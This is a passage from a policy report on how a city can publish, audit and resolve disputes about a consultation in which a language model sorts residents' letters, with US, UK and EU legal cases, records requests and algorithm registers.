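Other information is never safe to publish. For example, a list of participants' names would let an employer check that its drivers had not taken part, so only an auditor should see it.

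| When | What the city publishes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Who may take part, the options, the legal limits and the aggregation rule with a worked example | Officials cannot choose these to suit the scores |
| Before | Hashes of the language model, its prompt and its settings | Outsiders can later detect changes, but nobody can write letters to suit the prompt |
| During | The signed list of receipts, updated every evening | Participants can report a missing submission before the deadline |
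| During | The arguments received so far, without counts | People can answer them without learning which side is ahead |
| After | Exact totals with a proof, and the results under the main alternative rules | Anyone can check the count and see how much the choice of rule mattered |
| After | The smallest number of changed submissions that would have reversed the result | Readers can judge how easily exaggeration could have decided it |
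| After | The prompt, the list of themes, the error rates and the replies to each argument | Outsiders can examine how the city sorted and answered the letters |
| After | Letters whose writers have approved the published text | Readers can compare the replies with what people wrote |
| After | Group results and reruns, for large groups only | People can see a group's influence without learning anyone's scores |
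| Auditors only | Names, contact details and the record of who took part | Auditors can look for invented participants, and coercers cannot check who stayed away |
| Auditors only | Original letters and technical records | Auditors can check summaries, labels and signs of coordination without exposing private details |
| Auditors only | The exact thresholds for flagging coordinated submissions | A manipulator who knew them could stay just below them |
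| Nobody | One person's scores linked to her name | The count does not require them, and a buyer or employer could use them |

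## Enforcing the duty to consider through courts, records requests and auditors

A city could announce all of these publications and then not release some of them, or answer only the easy arguments. A resident's options depend first on the law that applies to the consultation.

### What the law requires

For most US federal rules, the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider and answer significant comments, as the Supreme Court restated in March 2015 in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (reproduced by vLex). Agencies have to answer these comments rather than count them, so they owe a reply to a lone fire officer who points out a blocked route as much as to a campaign.

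Courts require agencies to respond only to "significant and viable" alternatives, not to "every alternative device and thought conceivable by the mind of man", according to *Responding to Alternatives* in the Michigan Law Review. Courts have issued many judgments on the subject but have hardly defined which alternatives qualify or what counts as a response. For example, an agency could ignore a suggestion to deliver flour by airship, but ignoring a suggestion to use electric lorries would be risky.

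In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended enforcement of a federal pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not properly answered a question raised in public comments. The plan covered 23 states whose pollution drifts into other states, and commenters had asked what would happen if fewer states took part. The EPA replied only that the plan was severable, meaning that the rest would stay in force if a court removed some of it. The Court's majority wrote that the agency "offered no reasoned response", as quoted in Nossaman's *Supreme Court Clarifies Requirement for Agencies to Respond to Public Comments*. The vote was 5 to 4, and the suspension covered the states that had applied for it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

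Lawyers disagree about how much the case changed. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending EPA's "Good Neighbor" Emissions-Regulation Plan* notes that the Court relied on "long-settled standards", under which an agency must explain its response to all material comments. Fortin, in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, objects that the Court stopped the plan over a single oblique reference in one comment. Legal Planet reports that the EPA had argued that its record was already closed when the problem arose and that it had no duty to update the plan unless somebody requested reconsideration. The ruling was also preliminary, deciding only that the challengers would probably win.

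UK courts apply the four Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, and allow adequate time. The fourth is that "the product of consultation must be conscientiously taken into account". The UK Supreme Court applied them in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014).

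The London borough of Haringey lost part of its government funding for council tax relief and proposed to cut the relief for working-age claimants by 18% to 22%. It asked residents how to share out the cut, but the consultation document did not mention that the borough could instead raise council tax, spend less on services or use its reserves. Only about 20 of 1,287 responses referred to other ways of covering the shortfall. The judges unanimously found the consultation unlawful because the borough should have outlined the alternatives and explained why it had rejected them. Under this judgment, a city that asked residents to score options A, B and C might have to explain why it had left out electric lorries.

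But the court did not order a new consultation because it considered that disproportionate. The cut took effect in April 2013 and the judgment came in October 2014, so the resident who won had been paying the extra tax for a year and a half. A complaint procedure that takes weeks could correct such an error while the rule is still easy to change.

The European Union's founding treaty requires the European Commission to consult broadly. The Commission's 2021 guidelines call for 12 weeks of public consultation on major initiatives and a report on how the Commission used the results. They do not require it to answer each participant.

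### Why rights to an explanation do not cover general rules

EU law gives people stronger rights when a computer decides something about them personally. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) the customer could ask for an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people ask what role certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision that significantly affects them.

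Neither right helps much with a rule that spreads lorries over five streets, because the rule applies to everyone and the city has made no separate decision about the resident. She could use the GDPR to obtain the personal data the city holds about her, including her letter and probably the labels attached to it. This would help her check whether the system had represented her correctly, but she would not learn why B won. Article 86 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the EU has since changed its timetable for high-risk systems. Whatever the start date, the right covers only decisions about particular people.

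### Whether reading by AI satisfies the duty

The duties to consider and respond do not specify who must read each letter. Ministers and agency heads already rely on staff summaries, and nobody expects them to read every letter themselves. There can also be too many comments for one person to read. Caputo cites a US limit on fine-particle pollution, which took three years to revise and drew 700,000 comments. At one minute per comment, reading them all would take a full-time employee almost seven years. Caputo expects AI to help the agency's overseers too. A court or a residents' association could use a language model to search the published comments for arguments that the agency never answered.

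Skerry (2026) makes the opposing case in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes any use of AI in US rulemaking. She cites a warning that an agency's engagement with comments "could be quite superficial" if AI both read them and drafted the replies. A model may also draw on material from its training that is not in the official record. Staff would have to verify the model's output and look for what it had missed, which she thinks could take longer than having experts do the work from the start. She is less critical of using AI to sort comments by topic if people check the results thoroughly. A bill in Congress, H.R. 67, would name AI as a tool that agencies can use to assess mass comments.

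Skerry's point about missed material is the more serious one for a tool that sorts comments. The EPA lost in the Supreme Court over a question that, according to Fortin, a commenter had raised only in passing. Comment tools are weakest at handling such points, as the Scottish officials found when they had to add the label "Other" hundreds of times. But tired staff reading all the letters might miss the same sentence, so probably only the result matters legally. A challenger has little to complain about if the agency has answered every significant argument, but the agency cannot use the software as an excuse for missing one.

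This reasoning works less well if a model also drafts the replies and an official signs them unread. A good reply would show that the model had processed the argument, but not that anyone with the power to change the rule had thought about it. This practice is hard to reconcile with the British requirement of conscientious consideration. A city could reduce the risk by having a named official read each distinct argument in the writer's own words. For the thousand letters in the delivery example, this might take a few days.

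### The judgment on grants cancelled with ChatGPT

The closest US court judgment concerned grants rather than comments. In 2025 two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) went to the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research and culture. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that DOGE then adopted the answers and ended more than 1,400 grants.

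ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to give visitors an "inclusive" experience, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. In May 2026 a federal court found the grant terminations unconstitutional. It found that the government had violated freedom of speech by penalising ideas it disliked, and equal protection by cancelling grants for mentioning a particular race or sex.

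The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided context for its decisions. The court rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. It held that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

The court's reasoning about responsibility could easily apply to comments, although it ruled on constitutional rights rather than the duty to respond and did not decide whether an agency may read comments with a language model. If a city told a model to treat letters from tenants as less important, the city could hardly claim that the model had ignored the tenants on its own. The case also shows that a prompt can be valuable evidence, since the challengers could prove what DOGE had looked for because the question was in writing. Under the US Department of Transportation's seven-day deletion policy,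 such a prompt might no longer exist.

### Requests for records and lawsuits

People who suspect that an agency used AI first need evidence. US agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, and Caputo reports that the 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact". Outsiders can learn from an inventory that a tool exists, but they will usually need its prompts and outputs to see how it handled comments. They can request these under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency does not comply.

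In July 2025, Student Defense (2025), a legal group that represents students, asked the US Department of Education for records on whether and how it used AI to analyse comments. The group received no response and sued on 2 October, asking the court to make the department search for the records. In May 2026, Skerry wrote that the department appeared to have used AI on comments, still citing the group's complaint rather than any released record.

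Democracy Forward, another legal group, has sued four federal bodies, including the housing department and the White House budget office, after they acknowledged its requests for records but did not provide them. It wants the inputs and outputs of their AI systems, the instructions to staff, and any guidance that the government's personnel office has sent or received about analysing comments with AI. The personnel office's director, Scott Kupor, had suggested using AI to summarise comments.

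A White House memorandum requires agencies to assess the impact of a high-impact AI tool before deploying it. In March 2026 two groups, including PEER, which represents public employees, asked the EPA for records about AI in its chemical assessments. The agency found its inventory and its final impact assessments, but refused to release the impact assessments, citing a privilege that protects internal deliberation before a decision, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026). The agency could argue that each impact assessment helped it decide whether to deploy a tool, but the groups can reply that the assessments are final and the tools are already in use. PEER announced the groups' appeal on 15 September 2026.

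Even a successful records request may come too late to influence the rule. Student Defense's suit concerns records it requested in July 2025, and an agency can hold a consultation and issue a rule in less time than such a case takes. The city in the delivery example can avoid this delay by giving auditors the records as it creates them.

US practice might change soon. On 26 October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, asked people who have commented on rules about their experience. It is studying how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, and will accept responses until 28 December. National Law Review points out that the notice refers to "algorithmic tools" but does not specifically mention AI. The recommendations will not be binding, but according to the article, agencies will probably follow them promptly.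 Someone who never learned how an agency sorted her comment could respond by proposing a standard duty to tell commenters.

### Algorithm registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the software a government uses, with a short description of each system. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in 2020, and researchers have since counted 34 registers in the EU. If a system has a good entry, people might not need to file a records request to learn about it.

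*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews why register entries often fall short. The first registers covered mostly uncontroversial systems and left out sensitive ones such as welfare fraud detection. In the Netherlands, more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. A register that covers only what the EU's AI Act counts as AI may also exempt simple automatic formulas. The city would then register the model that sorts letters but not the formula that adds up scores and determines the winner.

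Peljto and colleagues also audited two German platforms. They turned a 2025 proposal for a national register into a checklist and marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, missing or impossible to check from outside. One platform describes itself as the central register for federal agencies, but agencies join voluntarily. In May 2026 it listed 115 active systems. Its fields for data protection assessments were empty for every system in the audit. Neither platform had a forum or similar channel where the public could ask questions or report problems with an entry. The audit gives all items equal weight, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing rights assessment, and the total number of gaps shows little about their severity.

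*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city's entry for Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide who can receive welfare benefits. The researchers worked with four municipal employees, two people from an ombudsman's office that investigates complaints against the city, and two from civil society groups. The entry recorded that the city had carried out two risk assessments, but not their findings or who had taken part.

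The researchers obtained one of the assessments. It mentioned "legal tests" before deployment without describing them, and reported errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". De Troya and colleagues then considered a hypothetical case in which the program wrongly denies a woman benefits. She complains to the city, which passes the complaint back to her caseworker. She then goes to the ombudsman, who asks how the program applies the law, receives the same vague assessment, and cannot tell whether her complaint is justified. The study had only eight participants, but the gaps in this scenario come from real documents.

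Registers still have some value inside government. Officials who fill in an entry have to consider the system's legal basis and risks, and earlier Dutch research found this to be a useful discipline. The ombudsman's staff told de Troya and colleagues that they cared more about how a citizen was affected than about how the system worked. An entry for a comment-sorting tool could serve both purposes if it gave the error rate for each theme, linked to the full assessment, and named the person who handles complaints.

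### Independent audits

A register entry contains what the agency chooses to disclose, so someone else has to check it. Caputo proposes three changes to US law that would make these checks routine. The first is a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system that contributes to an official action. This file would describe the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and would be part of the record that a court examines.

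He would also define when updating a system amounts to changing the rule it applies, which would require the agency to consult again. For example, if a permit system starts to refuse twice as many night deliveries after a software update, hauliers face a different rule even though the text hasn't changed. He would have courts base their deference on whether an agency had audited its AI systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, rather than on its general expertise.

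One audit could cover many decisions, which saves money, and it would give agencies a strong reason to test their tools. But an audit of average performance cannot show whether the tool found the fire officer's warning in a particular consultation. If judges deferred to the audit on that question too, a good score could protect an agency that had overlooked a decisive argument. Courts could instead accept the audit as evidence that the tool is generally suitable, but still examine whether the agency answered the comments in the case before them.

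An auditor that the agency selects and pays has a reason to please it. In the Netherlands, the city council appoints the municipal ombudsman, and the administration has to cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. A council could give its ombudsman a budget for technical experts and by contract require the supplier of any AI tool to give those experts access to it.

### A dispute procedure

An ombudsman with such powers could also decide individual disputes about the delivery rule. No existing procedure covers every step from registration to decision, so the one below is a proposal.

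Participants should be able to complain, and so should people the city excluded and people whose names appear on submissions they did not send. An association could complain on behalf of people who find the process difficult or fear their landlord. Complainants should not have to prove that an error changed the result before the ombudsman investigates, because only the city has the records that could show this.

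Complaints about missing or altered submissions should be made within two weeks after the city closes the list and before anyone calculates the totals, because nobody knows then which corrections would help their side. People could complain about labels, replies or the calculation for 30 days after the city publishes its decision and reasons. The 30 days should start only when the city has published everything it promised, so that it cannot shorten the time for complaints by publishing late.

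The city should keep the records longer than that. Cooley PubCo (2024) notes that the US Supreme Court's *Corner Post* decision in effect extended the time limit for challenging federal rules. The limit now runs from when a rule first harms the challenger, so a business that opens years later may still sue. A US agency might therefore need its prompts and labels long after the consultation. It could keep them in a sealed archive that only auditors and courts can open.

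**The evidence.** The participant should need only what she can reasonably have, and the city has to supply the rest within ten working days:

| Complaint | What the participant provides | What the city must produce |
|---|---|---|
| My submission is missing or altered | Her signed receipt | The stored submission and its entry on the public list |
| The system misread my letter | The passage it misread | The labels, prompt, model version and any corrections by officials |
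| Nobody answered my argument | The passage that contains it | The reply, its date and the official who read the argument |
| Officials changed the rules after seeing the scores | The change she suspects | The dated announcement and its hash |
| Somebody used my name | A statement and proof of identity | Technical records, for the ombudsman only |

If the city cannot produce a record it was required to keep, the ombudsman should decide that point in the participant's favour, so that the city does not benefit from losing evidence.

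The ombudsman's experts should do their independent rerun on a copy of the data the city deposited when submissions closed. They first try to reproduce the published result without correcting anything. If they can't, the city has to explain the difference before anyone discusses individual complaints. They then make the corrections one at a time, so that everyone can see which ones matter. If a language model produced the labels, they need to do repeated runs.

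**When an error reopens the decision.** When people submit scores, arithmetic can show whether missing submissions could have changed the result. Suppose B leads A by 240 points, and one missing submission can change that lead by at most 10. If the city has lost 20 submissions and can't recover them, A could gain at most 200 points on B. The city should admit the loss, but B would still have won. If it has lost 30, A could gain up to 300, so the result is uncertain. The city could then ask those 30 people for their scores again, which is much less work than asking all thousand.

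An altered submission can change the lead by twice as much. If someone entered 10 for A and 0 for B, and the record swaps the two scores, correcting it changes the lead by 20. Thirteen such errors would be enough to reverse the result.

An overlooked argument has no such limit. The ombudsman would have to ask whether it could reasonably have led to a different rule. The fire officer's warning clearly could have, so the city should reconsider its decision and publish new reasons. A second letter that raised a point the city had already answered would only need a link to the existing reply. The official who made the decision should not judge whether an argument mattered, since she has an interest in saying it did not.

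Some errors should always reopen the decision. If officials changed the aggregation rule or the definition of who may take part after seeing the scores, no calculation can show what people would have entered under honest conditions. Leaving out a realistic option without explaining why, as Haringey did, should also reopen the decision. Reopening is still easy a month after the decision, but Haringey's scheme had been running for 18 months when the UK Supreme Court ruled on it.

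The rule could take effect while the ombudsman considers complaints, unless she suspends it. US courts deciding whether to suspend a rule during a challenge consider how likely the challenger is to win, whether she would suffer irreparable harm without a suspension, how much a suspension would injure others, and where the public interest lies. A suspension would be justified if the rule blocked a fire engine's only route, but not if the complaint were only about the label on one letter, especially if suspending the rule would leave the bakery without flour.

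The ombudsman should also look for patterns across complaints. De Troya and colleagues warn that a city that handles complaints one at a time may never notice that they share a cause. If six people complain that the tool missed their point about reversing alarms, the experts should check all the letters for that point, including those from people who did not complain. Identical complaints from a campaign can receive a single decision, so an organised group cannot delay the rule by sending thousands of them.

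A participant who disagrees with the ombudsman can still go to court. She would bring the city's records and an independent calculation, so the judge would not have to rely on the city's account of how it treated her submission.
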